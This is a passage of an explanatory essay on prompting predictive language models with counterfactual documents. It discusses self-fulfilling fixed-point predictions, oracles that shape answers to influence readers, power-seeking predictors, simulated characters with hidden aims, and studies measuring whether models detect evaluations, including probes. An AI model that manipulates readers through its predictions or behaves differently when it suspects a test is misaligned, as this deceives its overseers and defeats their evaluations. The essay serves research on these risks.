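In the best-known example, the pair of headings described earlier, the label "ARC Technical Report" changed the model's output from an essay on why no single solution exists to a supposed full solution. Hubinger and colleagues say that each sample was their first attempt. They ran the model at temperature zero, which makes it always take the most probable next token, so the samples show which token was most probable at each step but not by how much.

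They also tried davinci, an older base model without the tuning. At temperature zero it mostly produced repetition and memorized passages. In one sample, it continued the heading as a sentence saying that a full solution "would require a lot of work". Like GPT-3.5, davinci seemed to treat the title as implausible, but adding the ARC label, which had worked on GPT-3.5, didn't seem to help. An earlier draft of the paper used a future date instead of the label in one example, which Hubinger and colleagues removed when further tests left them unsure that the effect was real.

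Their evidence on future dates comes from two observations. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present, even when they explicitly told it to write from a later date. They also asked it whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often, though not always, accepted an article dated before 2022 and rejected the same article with a later date, even when nothing else in the text indicated the year.

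Hubinger and colleagues admit that the judgments were inconsistent. The model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it again when the date was changed to 2100. It accepted a story about the Democrats' success in the midterm elections in odd-numbered years, which have no midterms, and a story about snow in New York in July. A model that misses such things probably did not reject 2050 by reasoning carefully about where the article could have come from. Hubinger and colleagues say only that they "weakly believe" GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction.

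In the last test, the model wrote an article on the future of AI and credited it at the end to "an AI writer". When Hubinger and colleagues asked for the author at the start instead, the model gave the name Sophia. The model may have inferred an AI author from its own bland prose. Another possible explanation is that naming the author at the very end of an article is typical of machine-written text. The tuning may also have made the model more inclined to call itself an AI. Hubinger and colleagues could reproduce the sample on the same day but not later, apparently because OpenAI had changed the model in between.

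### When the predictor continues its own text

If the first explanation is right, the model applied back inference to words it had generated itself. This is hard to avoid, because text generation usually feeds every token back in as input. After a few pages, most of the predictor's input is its own output. It may then infer that the next words will be whatever it generates next. It could also infer this about a text that a person wrote, if it treats itself as a likely author.

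Hubinger and colleagues argue that prediction stops constraining the model at all once the model's own output is the continuation it is predicting. A prediction *q*, which assigns a probability to each possible continuation, is accurate if it matches *p*, the probabilities with which those continuations really occur. If a human is writing the report, *p* depends on the human, so *q* can be wrong. But if the model's output is the continuation, *p* = *q* whatever *q* is. Any output would then be a correct prediction, including a page of excellent research, a lasagne recipe or a page filled with the letter x.

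The usual training loss makes things slightly worse. Its expected value is −Σ over *c* of *p*(*c*) × log *q*(*c*). When *p* = *q*, this is the entropy of *q*, which measures how uncertain the model is about its own output and is zero when the model is certain what it will write. If anything in the model still favored a low loss, it would favor predictable output, and the page of x's is perfectly predictable.

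Treutlein gives toy examples of what happens when a model learns from its own predictions. If a copy of the model writes one token after a fixed prompt, and the model then trains on that token, many repetitions may leave it confident in a single token. If the model predicts a number and then trains on that number plus one, its predictions rise forever. If it trains on only the last digit of that sum, its predictions may cycle. Treutlein calls these procedures unrealistic, but he thinks close copies of a model will probably contribute text to its training data.

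A real model would have to resolve the question somehow. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* reports that in preliminary tests, GPT-3 seemed to use a general idea of how people react to its output, which is fairly harmless. A stronger model might simulate a weaker copy of itself, which simulates a still weaker copy, and so on until the chain ends. Or it might look for a fixed point, a prediction that comes true because the model makes it, just as a forecast that a share price will fall can cause the fall by making people sell. The fixed point is the most dangerous possibility, because the model would be choosing its text partly for its effect on the world.

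In *the void* (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist raises a related problem: teaching a chat assistant to think of itself as a next-token predictor leaves its character underdetermined, because the question of what it would do next refers back to itself. He recommends that developers not do this. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) treats the same circularity as the beginning of agency. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely because the predictor holds it, as when someone's expectation of picking up a glass of water leads to picking it up. On this view, a self-predicting model writes whatever its training has biased it to expect of itself. That is a reasonable account of why assistants don't lapse into noise, but it has no full mathematical model yet, and a base model hasn't been trained to be any particular character.

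### Histories that lead to the predictor

A predictor that knows about itself creates a further difficulty for counterfactual histories. The prompt isn't its only evidence, since it can also take into account that it exists. If *E* is the fact that somebody built this predictor, and *w* is a possible history, then:

P(*w* | *x*, *E*) is proportional to P(*w*) × P(*x* | *w*) × P(*E* | *w*)

The last factor favors histories in which people build the predictor. Even if a predictor accepts the 1985 ban in prompt B, it still has to work out what happened afterwards. Suppose the ban holds in 999 histories out of 1,000, and in the other one governments lift it soon after the article appears and the computer industry grows extremely fast. Suppose also that the chance of anyone building this predictor is one in a billion if the ban holds, through some secret project, and one in 1,000 if governments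 lift it. The ban has a 99.9% chance of holding without *E*, but *E* makes the odds about a thousand to one that governments lift it. The rest of the article might then describe a growing campaign against the ban, or hint at a hidden laboratory.

This resembles Jermyn's worry that airplanes would turn up in a history without an industrial revolution, except that here the predictor would assume its own existence. That would defeat the purpose of the ban, which the user invented to keep AI out of the world where the article is written. Hubinger and colleagues note that the predictor might also take its size, its architecture and the amount of its training data as fixed. Each of these assumptions would narrow the choice to histories that produce nearly the same machine.

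Asking only about the period between the end of the training data and the predictor's construction does not solve the problem either. The construction date can differ between imagined histories, so the predictor might predict that it exists earlier than it really did. Even in a history without this predictor, similar models might exist, and the predictor could treat their output as a guide to its own.

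Prompt A is consistent with the predictor's existence, but the people in the 2031 it describes might well use the predictor. Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning generative models with restrictions*, points out that we are already planning to query such a model, so simulated researchers will probably want to query it too. Part of the 2031 report might then be the predictor's own output, which brings back the circularity. A user could add to the prompt that nobody in 2031 consults predictive models, but Jermyn thinks this is so unlikely that the predictor may attribute it to an AI manipulating the world.

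It is unclear whether a predictor would reason like this. Every training document comes from the one history that led to the predictor, so neither a model that tacitly assumed its own creation nor one that never considered the matter would make mistakes for training to correct. People easily imagine a past in which they were never born, and a predictor could do the same with prompt B if it treated the ban as something to suppose rather than as evidence about its own past.

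## Knowing that the input is a prompt and acting on it

A child in an exam reads that a train leaves Leeds at nine and travels at 60 miles an hour. She knows that an examiner invented the train, but she works out when it arrives. If someone asked her to guess what comes next on the page, she would say "Question 2". In both cases she believes that an examiner made up the problem.

A predictor that attributes prompt A to a user can also continue it in more than one way. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a model might generalize from its training once it knows that someone is prompting it. It might *extend the prompt*, predicting what would come next in the prompt or question. Or it might *predict the camera*, working out what its camera would most likely show if the text in the prompt existed. A user who wants the rest of the 2031 report needs a model that predicts the camera, and it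 does no harm if that model also knows who typed the text.

Hubinger and colleagues see little hope of keeping a strong model from recognizing prompts, because a user can hardly be confident that a prompt contains nothing too hard to fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048. They put more hope in a model that recognizes the prompt and still writes the most likely continuation "were that conditional to actually occur in its training corpus". They think a model could quite plausibly learn to do this, though they are very uncertain.

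### Narrow and broad cameras

What a model does with a prompt it has recognized depends largely on what it has learned its camera to be. A narrow camera is one physical process, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". The model may be unsure about details such as the end date, but it considers only kinds of data collection that exist in the world. A broad camera is any data stream that fits what the model has seen. A model with a broad camera treats the source as another unknown, makes a prediction for each candidate stream, and weights the predictions by how probable each stream is. Hubinger and colleagues call this model a general inductor.

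Let *x* be the input and *c* a continuation, as before, and let *T* be the statement that the input came through the process that gathered the training data. The two predictions are:

Narrow camera: P(*c* | *x*, *T*)

Broad camera: P(*T* | *x*) × P(*c* | *x*, *T*) + P(not *T* | *x*) × P(*c* | *x*, not *T*)

A predictor with a narrow camera takes *T* as given, so even if it is certain that a user typed the text this morning, that belief doesn't affect its prediction. If a predictor with a broad camera is equally certain, P(*T* | *x*) is close to zero, and its prediction comes almost entirely from the last term, which concerns text that never went through the training pipeline. For a deployed model, most such text is prompts, so predicting the camera is in effect the same as extending the prompt.

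Given prompt A, the opening of the 2031 report, a predictor with a broad camera bases its prediction on all the streams that produce such text. Users produce it far more often than anyone else, so the predictor writes what tends to follow a user's text. A predictor with a narrow camera bases its prediction only on the ways such a text could have got into its training corpus. That rules out the user at the keyboard and leaves a genuine report, fiction or a hoax, or a published prompt. If the camera has a strict end date before 2031, that also rules out the genuine report, and the user will probably get fiction or text from a counterfactual present.

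If the end date is open, corroborating details become much more useful. In the invented numbers for prompt A, fiction and hoaxes start out 10,000 times as probable as a genuine report, and each batch of details divides those odds by 500. Two independent batches therefore make the genuine report 25 times as probable as fiction and hoaxes, whereas it took eight batches to put it ahead of a user's prompt.

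The end date is not a problem for Prompt B, the 2015 article that takes a ban on computing research for granted, because the camera covers 2015. A narrow camera rules out a user as the source of the text, but the article could appear in the corpus even if the ban never happened. To treat the ban as real, the predictor would have to suppose a different past, and neither kind of camera makes it do that.

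Even for prompt A, the narrow camera fails if the training data contain many prompts, because the text's most probable source may then be a published collection of prompts. The next table continues the invented example, with two batches of corroboration and an open end date, and shows how probable the genuine report becomes as developers remove prompts from the training data.

| Prompts among the training texts | Probability of a genuine report |
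|---|---|
| One in 100 | 0.025% |
| One in 10,000 | 2% |
| One in a million | 69% |
| None | 96% |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because they assume that a second batch of details is as convincing as the first. Even so, they suggest that cleaning up most of the prompts achieves very little. A corpus gathered in 2026 includes many published prompts, some in the appendices of research papers, so one in a million would be a hard standard to meet.

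### Why training does not choose between them

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its loss, the sum of −log *q*(next token | text so far) over the training corpus, where *q* is the probability that the model assigns. Every input in that sum came through the camera, so *T* is true of all of them. If a model with a broad camera can tell that it is in training, it sets P(*T* | *x*) to one and makes the same predictions as a model with a narrow camera. The two models then have the same loss, so training cannot favor either. Prompts typed after training do not contribute to the loss.

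A model with a broad camera that cannot tell whether it is in training predicts slightly worse because it gives some weight to other streams, so training reduces that weight. But training does this only for texts like those in the corpus. The model would therefore continue a user's prompt as a document if the prompt looked just like an ordinary document. A report from 2031 does not look like an ordinary document, so how much harm a broad camera does depends on how well the model can spot a prompt.

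*Training goals for large language models* makes this point more generally. No amount of text fully determines what a model should predict for new prompts, so the predictions depend partly on its inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and a training method to favor some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Treutlein is not very worried about prompts that resemble the training data. Models usually see each training text only once and still reach a low loss, so they must be generalizing to new text from the same source. He expects more trouble when prompts are further from that source, as prompts A and B are by design.

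The assumption that every training input is an ordinary document is becoming less accurate, because models have written or influenced a growing share of the data. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that this partly undermines the related argument that pretraining gives a model no reason to consider the effects of its own output. But it does not help to choose a camera, because a logged conversation in the corpus is a training text like any other, and both kinds of predictor will learn to continue the log.

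Models that do equally well on data like their training data can differ on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compares such models, which differ only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. In every application it covers, some of the models did better than others on stress tests. *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More than Statistical Generalization* argues that two language models can also behave very differently even when they have equivalent test loss and assign almost the same probabilities.

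A model may not settle on one rule. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* describes language models that keep switching between shallow and more general solutions during training. Some still switched after trillions of tokens, many times the amount that a standard guideline recommends for models of their size. The paper attributes this to the two kinds of solution competing for limited capacity, with the most recent data determining which one prevails. Larger models also switched on harder tasks. None of these studies tests cameras, so they show only that inferring a model's camera from its loss would be unwise.

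### Which camera is simpler

If the loss doesn't determine which camera the model learns, the inductive bias must. A common guess is that training favors rules that need little information to specify, given what the model already knows about the world. Hubinger and colleagues note that, by this measure, specifying how the data were collected takes almost no extra information, because the model already knows it. Specifying how to generalize from that fact takes more. A narrow camera needs a rule for cases that never came up in training, such as several possible data streams or a world with no humans left to collect data. A general inductor needs no such rule, because it infers the source from each input. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suspect that the broad camera is the simplest, since the narrow one has to include at least a restriction to physical cameras.

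The best argument on the other side is that a network with limited capacity might not represent exotic sources at all, because considering every possible source takes a lot of computation and most exotic ones never improve a prediction in training. Hubinger and colleagues raise this hope, but reply that a model with a very general method of searching for explanations would include the exotic ones as a side effect. In a footnote, they suggest that a strong bias toward fast computation might make such a model hard to learn. Real training probably has some bias toward simplicity and some toward speed, and nobody knows how they balance.

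A model could also fall in between. Prompts are common and well documented, so a network that never represents strange hypotheses might still treat a user as a possible source of its input. The argument about effort is therefore much stronger against strange hypotheses than against the hypothesis that the input is a prompt.

Hubinger and colleagues also worry about a third kind of model, which has a goal of its own and predicts well only because doing so serves that goal. It needs no built-in camera, because it can work out for each input which way of predicting would gain it the most power. But it has to specify how to tell whether it is achieving its goal, which amounts to a camera pointed at something else, such as the number of paperclips in the world. Which of the three models is simplest then depends on which camera takes the least information to describe.

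### Data from a simulation

A broad camera admits stranger sources than users. One is a simulation: the predictor's data might come from an artificial world that somebody else is running on a computer. The argument for taking this seriously comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that counts every possible computer program as a potential source. The probability of a string of symbols *s* is:

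P(*s*) = Σ over all programs *p* that print *s* of 2^(−length of *p*)

Short programs get the most weight, however long they take to run. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers using this method to predict what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and their immediate surroundings, another the whole Earth, and another the entire universe from its beginning. The universe may have the shortest description, because its starting conditions could be simpler than the Earth's, though the program would still have to pick out the person's typing. Another program could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

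Those inhabitants could influence anyone who relied on the predictions by predicting accurately until they had earned enough weight, then changing the output just before an important decision. The essay estimates that such a universe could take as little as 16 bytes to specify, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few fixed rules. It estimates that describing someone making an important decision with this method would take about a million bytes.

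According to the essay, a program that predicts correctly and later misbehaves doesn't have to be longer than one that only predicts correctly. The program's inhabitants work out the plan to misbehave for themselves, so nobody has to write it into the program and it adds no length.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, by a former skeptic, finds no obvious logical flaw in Paul Christiano's argument, partly because Solomonoff induction does not assume that a computer inside the world is running it. But for the problem to arise, another universe would have to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly, and have vast computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about influencing other universes. That universe's share of the probability would also shrink each time an important moment passed without interference. The essay tentatively concludes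 that the problem probably does not arise in practice.

The argument is also more doubtful for language models. Treutlein observes that a simulation is simpler because it singles out one stream of observations, which removes the need to locate that stream in a larger world. A language model has to produce suitable text for any prompt, so a simulation would have much less of this advantage. Real networks also can't search through all programs, so the argument applies to them only if training produces something like a general inductor.

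Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless list the problem among the major challenges for their proposal. A predictor that believes it is in a simulation might predict that the people running the simulation will step in and alter the world. It might believe it is in a simulation from the start, or come to suspect so after seeing something very improbable in a prompt. Extra conditions don't help, because anything a user can describe could also happen in a simulation. Asking about an earlier date doesn't help either, although it lowers the probability that a superintelligence already exists. A narrow camera does solve the problem, because a camera in a simulation is a different camera.

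Users explain prompt A far better than simulators do, for the same reasons that they explain it better than a hidden superintelligence does. Simulation becomes more relevant if a user somehow convinces a predictor with a broad camera that no user is involved.

### The predictor's knowledge and the author's

Suppose a predictor with a narrow camera knows that a user typed prompt A and is writing the rest of the report. The researcher it is predicting knows nothing about the user. If the predictor put its own knowledge into the text, the report might comment on the person reading it or mention events that its author never heard of. To continue the report well, the predictor has to use its knowledge to work out who the author is and what they know, and then include only what that author would write.

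The predictor often has to know more than any one author. Treutlein gives the example of a journalist who reports on an event using several sources. A model that sees only the headline has to infer what happened, which requires a detailed picture of both the world and the journalist's state of mind. Treutlein also distinguishes the model, which produces every text, from the people it simulates, each of whom appears only for certain prompts and may have quite different aims. A model that never plans ahead can still write what a person who plans ahead would write.

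A model could also act on its situation without understanding it. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues describe a prompt that explains the model's situation and asks what a human would do in it. The predicted human would then understand the situation and reason about it, even if the model did not understand its own situation.

Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, make a similar distinction about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. They describe two ways an oracle might predict a counterfactual world. It could understand the real world, including its own existence, but have the objective of predicting an imaginary one. Or it could believe that the imaginary world is real. They expect changing the objective to be much easier. Removing an oracle's knowledge of itself is difficult, because it might work out that it exists from a fact as ordinary as "machines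 can make predictions".

Rubi and Johannes would still prefer the ignorant oracle for safety reasons, because an oracle that knows about its readers could choose its answers for their effect. They compare it to a person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight, who knows that both are fictional and may choose an answer to impress friends. An oracle that understands the real world might similarly shape its imaginary one to influence us. It might also imagine worlds that are easy to predict, since nobody can check what would have happened in them. Knowing about the query is therefore harmless only if the predictor doesn't choose its answers for their effect.

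### When the predicted person works it out

The predicted author may also come to suspect that they are in a simulation. Some people already believe this about themselves, and a predictor should describe them as believing it. Hubinger and colleagues think this becomes a problem if a predicted person finds evidence that a real person in the same position would not have. The predicted person might then behave differently from the real one, and even try to influence the world outside the simulation.

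Predicted characters could find evidence that they are in a simulation from errors in their world, since no simulation is perfect. The predictor controls what its characters think, so it might keep them from noticing, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that this could make the simulation less accurate. Even a perfectly consistent world could reveal that it is simulated if the condition is strange enough. They imagine a company that asks a model to continue an interview with Bill Gates and runs its business on the answers. As the questions turned to the company's daily decisions, the predicted Gates might well conclude that he was in a simulation.

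Prompt A is somewhat exposed to this. By 2031, safety researchers will know that people ask predictors for future research, so a researcher who suddenly makes a remarkable advance has some reason to wonder whether it comes from such a prompt. The author in prompt B has much less reason to wonder, because they have lived for thirty years in a world without computing research.

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* considers a predicted person who has hidden aims and waits for proof that the text is reaching real people. The factors of RSA-2048 could serve as proof if they became known only after the model's training. The user might write that this person already believes the factors are known, but anyone who could be fooled about that may have poor judgment elsewhere. The user could instead describe someone who doubts that the world is a simulation, but each addition makes the condition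 less likely, and unlikely conditions caused the original problem.

A predicted person can act only through the words that the predictor writes, so the danger comes from those words. Treutlein mentions text that breaks into computer systems or persuades its readers to do something harmful. Only a very capable predictor could write such text. Hubinger and colleagues list as an open question whether today's models ever predict people who know that an AI is predicting them.

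### When the predictor should know

In one respect, users may need the predictor to understand its situation. Hubinger and colleagues consider asking a predictor only about the past, which no prediction can change, to keep it from choosing forecasts that come true because people read them. For example, a user in 2026 might ask for a newspaper's market report from a particular day in 2015.

This works only if the predictor knows that 2015 is over. If it believed the date in the prompt and concluded that it was running in 2015, it might think that the market had yet to react to its report. It would be wrong, but it could still choose its text to bring about the reaction it expected. A predictor that completely believes the date in the prompt is therefore unsuitable here, though a user might want one in other cases.

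Conditioning on a counterfactual world without predictors is different, because a predictor's output can't change a world where nobody reads it. This holds whether the predictor believes it is in that world or knows it is not, so Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the condition should work either way. Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, relies on the same principle. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) found that a plain sequence predictor could play this role without a reward function. The protection covers only the imagined world, however, so a predictor that knew about its real readers and cared how they reacted could still try to influence them.

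Prompt B describes a world of this kind. If the predictor accepts the ban on computing research, nobody in 2015 has a predictor to use, and it doesn't matter what year the predictor thinks it is. Prompt A has neither protection, because 2031 is still to come and researchers in that year may well read what predictors write.

The imagined world must also have no predictors at all. Rubi and Johannes describe two companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, each with an oracle that assumes nobody will see its own forecast of semiconductor prices. Each oracle still expects people to see the other's forecast, so the two adjust to each other until their forecasts confirm each other. The same can happen with a single oracle that assumes it doesn't exist, because people who want an important question answered will probably build another one. Describing a world where all computing research is banned prevents this,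 but describing one where only a single institute's predictor is switched off does not.

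## Whether models can tell constructed text from genuine text

The main theoretical reason to expect a strong predictor to recognize a made-up document is that some features of the real world are much easier to check than to produce. The usual example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. One multiplication would be enough to check its prime factors, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has found them.

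Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors in September 2026 to factor a 270-digit number from the same series as RSA-2048. An extrapolation on the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) puts RSA-2048 at about 35 billion times harder. A rumor in late November that someone had cracked RSA-2048 led Germany's cybersecurity agency to review the claim, but Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, found no public evidence for it.

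Suppose a user wants a predictor to continue a 2045 newspaper article that announces the factors and prints them. The user doesn't have the factors and must make up two numbers, so a predictor can detect that the article is false by multiplying them. The user can leave the numbers out, but it is hard to know everything else a predictor could check.

Few documents contain prime factors, but ordinary text is full of small facts that have to agree, such as a date and its day of the week, or a percentage in the abstract and the table it comes from. Real authors make mistakes too, so one mistake proves little. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a document contains 50 such details, that a genuine author gets each one right 99% of the time, and that a user making the document up gets each one right 95% of the time. Each correct detail multiplies the odds that the document is made up by 0.95/0.99,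 or about 0.96, and each mistake multiplies them by 0.05/0.01, or five. If all 50 details are right, the odds that the document is genuine rise about eightfold. If three are wrong, the odds that it is made up rise about 18-fold.

The predictor still has to notice the slips. GPT-3.5 missed even wrong election years and seasons in the newspaper test, so in 2023 such checks were unlikely to expose a user's prompt. A check that is easy for a computer may also be hard for a base model, which cannot run a program or work through a long multiplication before it predicts the next word. Assistants with tools can check more. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reasoned in 89% of runs of a simulated security exercise that its tool results were fabricated, and in one run considered whether a certificate would verify with real cryptography.

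Other features are easier to produce than to check. Anyone can multiply two secret primes and publish the product, but a reader who has only the product has no known quick way to establish that it has exactly two prime factors. A short program can turn a secret seed into a million digits that no known practical test can distinguish from random digits. Documents contain many details that a user can easily invent and the predictor cannot check, such as a sample's serial number or a remark that a colleague made in a corridor.

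Prompt A, the opening of the 2031 report, consists mostly of such features, so a predictor may assign its claims a low probability but cannot find a contradiction. Prompt B, the 2015 article, fails the first check against the training data.

Hubinger and colleagues reason that a predictor that writes the opening itself would not notice anything wrong if it were better at generating realistic text than at recognizing its own. They expect recognizing such text to be easier than generating it because of cases like RSA-2048, whose factors are easy to check but hard to find. They accept that the reverse may hold for some kinds of problem.

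### Telling a test from ordinary use

Most measurements concern a related ability called evaluation awareness, which means telling whether an input is a test or ordinary use. Laine, Chughtai and colleagues made an early attempt to measure it in 2024 with the Situational Awareness Dataset, which covers seven components of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. In one part, called Stages, the model identifies which stage of a model's life a text comes from. Later researchers mostly use a version with 400 questions. For each question, the model reads a short text and decides whether it comes from testing or from deployment, meaning use by real customers.

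Needham, Edkins and colleagues built a dedicated test in 2025. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, describe it as 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, which nine leading models of the time sorted into tests and real use. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, models that use tools to carry out a task. People reached about 0.92, according to Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*

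These scores are AUROCs, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". An AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation:

AUROC = P(score of a test > score of a real conversation) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal)

Suppose a model scores three tests 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two real conversations 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each test with each conversation makes six pairs, and the test has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing averages 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

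Li and colleagues updated the test for newer models and benchmarks. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models read them. After each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation probably came from a test suite. The transcript's score was the fraction of answers that pointed to a test. They used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the questions separately for each model, because using the same questions for every model could understate a model's ability by as much as 0.08.

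The AUROCs ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Among each company's models, the newest did best. Newer models have since replaced all the leading ones in this comparison, so the highest score today is probably above 0.89.

Asking a model whether a text it has read is a test may itself make it more inclined to say yes. Li and colleagues use the AUROC partly for this reason, since it depends only on the ranking of the scores, which stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. They admit that this fails if the question raises some scores more than others, for example those of ambiguous real conversations. They also assume, without testing it, that the models answer honestly.

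### What the models respond to

A model could score well on these tests by recognizing multiple-choice questions. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models to classify prompts and explain their reasoning, then had another model sort the explanations. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, over 90% of the reasoning concerned the prompt's layout or artificial-looking details such as mock websites. At around 12 billion parameters, this share fell to about 60%, and about 35% came from remembering a known benchmark or reasoning about the purpose of the question. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's explanation may not match what produced its answer, but a second method that traced the answers to individual tokens agreed with the explanations.

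Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models on 500 of the chat transcripts from the 2025 test. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. They then used a set of prompts in which layout and purpose vary independently, so that some real requests look like benchmark questions and some test items look like casual chat. The best score on this set was 0.622. The instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, hardly better than guessing.

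Small changes of wording also affect the models' accuracy. Nayan and colleagues had a model paraphrase the Stages questions neutrally, which significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 models and raised that of others. A neutral paraphrase would probably not matter to a human reader.

### Probes

Researchers can also look for the distinction inside the model, without asking it anything. Each layer of the model represents every token in a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input.

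Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. If *a*(*x*) is the list of activations at the last token of a prompt *x*, the probe is the average difference within the pairs:

*v* = average over the pairs of [*a*(real-user prompt) − *a*(evaluator prompt)]

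The score of a new text is *a*(*x*) · *v* / |*v*|, which measures how far its activations point in that direction. A high score means the text resembles real use. Heidari and colleagues tested this on 200 prompts, half from real conversations and half from an honesty benchmark. In all six open models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7, though at several other layers it fell below chance. Choosing the best layer inflates the result somewhat, but random directions did not separate the prompts in the same way.

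At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark showed no sign of suspicion. The probe's score was a poor predictor of how much suspicion an answer contained, with a correlation below 0.19 across all models and layers.

In the earlier paper *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained 480 probes on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, one for each of its 80 layers on each of six datasets. The best probe scored 0.829 on the Stages questions, but its training data came from the same dataset. A probe trained on simple artificial pairs scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for a classifier that used only the length of the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe trained on artificial pairs to four sets of prompts that researchers use to test models for deception. It classified as tests all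 of the prompts about insider trading and 94% of those about deliberate underperformance, but only 37% of a set of short descriptions of realistic situations.

Devbunova asked whether such probes detect that a prompt is a test or only that it is laid out like one. She trained one probe on benchmark questions and real chats, as earlier work had done, and another on data in which half the test questions were laid out like chats and half the chats like benchmark questions. To make the swapped prompts, she had a model rewrite real requests as benchmark questions, and she used opening lines from a dialogue-comprehension test as casual test items. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

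| Prompts | Usual training | Training with mixed layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real chats rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe learned to recognize only the layout. The second did much better, so the activations contain information beyond layout, but what it learned is less clear. All of its real requests came from one collection of chats, and a probe can separate that collection from the others without detecting whether a request is a test. Devbunova used one eight-billion-parameter model and describes some of her data as stand-ins for real data.

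### Base models

The models in these tests were mostly assistants, but the user of prompt A wants a base model. The few results on base models suggest that they can already tell constructed text from genuine text, and that further training makes them better at it.

Nayan and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, improved the AUROC on the chat transcripts by between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. Tenfold more parameters added only about 0.07, and training a model to reason at length gave no reliable improvement. Instruction tuning raised Gemma 2 9B by 0.17 to 0.676 and Llama 3.1 8B by 0.15 to 0.644, so both base versions scored about 0.5, which is chance.

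That low score may only show that a base model doesn't answer questions reliably, since it may extend a question instead of answering it. Probes avoid this problem, and in nearly every model that Nayan and colleagues examined, a probe separated tests from real use better than the model's own answers did.

Heidari and colleagues studied intermediate versions of Olmo 3, an open family whose developers publish the model after each stage of training. Probes already separated tests from real conversations in the base versions. The separation improved after the first stage of tuning, on example answers, and then stayed about the same. The probes' direction also changed. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) between the base and tuned versions was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one. Among the tuned versions it was at least 0.998. Only 0.5% and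 0.9% of the base models' answers showed any sign of suspicion, compared with 3.7% and 3.4% after the first stage of tuning.

So a base model learns some difference between the two kinds of text just from being trained to predict. But the comparison is again between real chats and a benchmark, so that difference could be largely layout and topic.

### Why evaluation awareness is a poor stand-in

In all of these tests, both kinds of text are prompts. Someone wrote the benchmark question to get a response from a model, and a real user asks for help with a spreadsheet for the same reason. The predictor reading prompt A instead has to decide whether anyone was addressing a model at all. A model could sort every transcript in these tests correctly and still mistake a user's imitation of a newspaper article for a real one, or recognize the imitation without being able to tell which users are evaluators.

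Some skill may well carry over, because both tasks involve noticing that a text is artificial. But scores correlate poorly even between tests that are supposed to measure the same ability. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures related to evaluation awareness across their models, and only one of the 15 correlations was significant, the one between sorting chat transcripts and resisting changes in how a harmful request is framed. If a model's score on one test of evaluation awareness is such a poor guide to its score on another, it is unlikely to be a good guide to whether the model can recognize a fake report from 2031.

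The tests also ask the model directly. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper bound, reasoning that a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. A user who types prompt A asks no such question, and how the predictor represents the source matters only if it affects the next words. Assistants sometimes bring up the subject unasked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during its training, but a base model gets no such training.

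An AUROC also does not account for how common each kind of text is, which mattered a great deal for prompt A. A detector that flags 80% of prompts and 20% of genuine documents has an AUROC of 0.80, and its flag raises the odds that a text is a prompt fourfold. If one text in 10,000 is a prompt, a flagged text is still almost certainly a genuine document. In the invented numbers for prompt A, the content alone favored a prompt over a genuine report by 100,000 to one, so a fourfold change in either direction makes no practical difference. This kind of detection could change the outcome mainly for ordinary-looking prompts, whose content is not improbable.

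### Authenticity, authorship and dates

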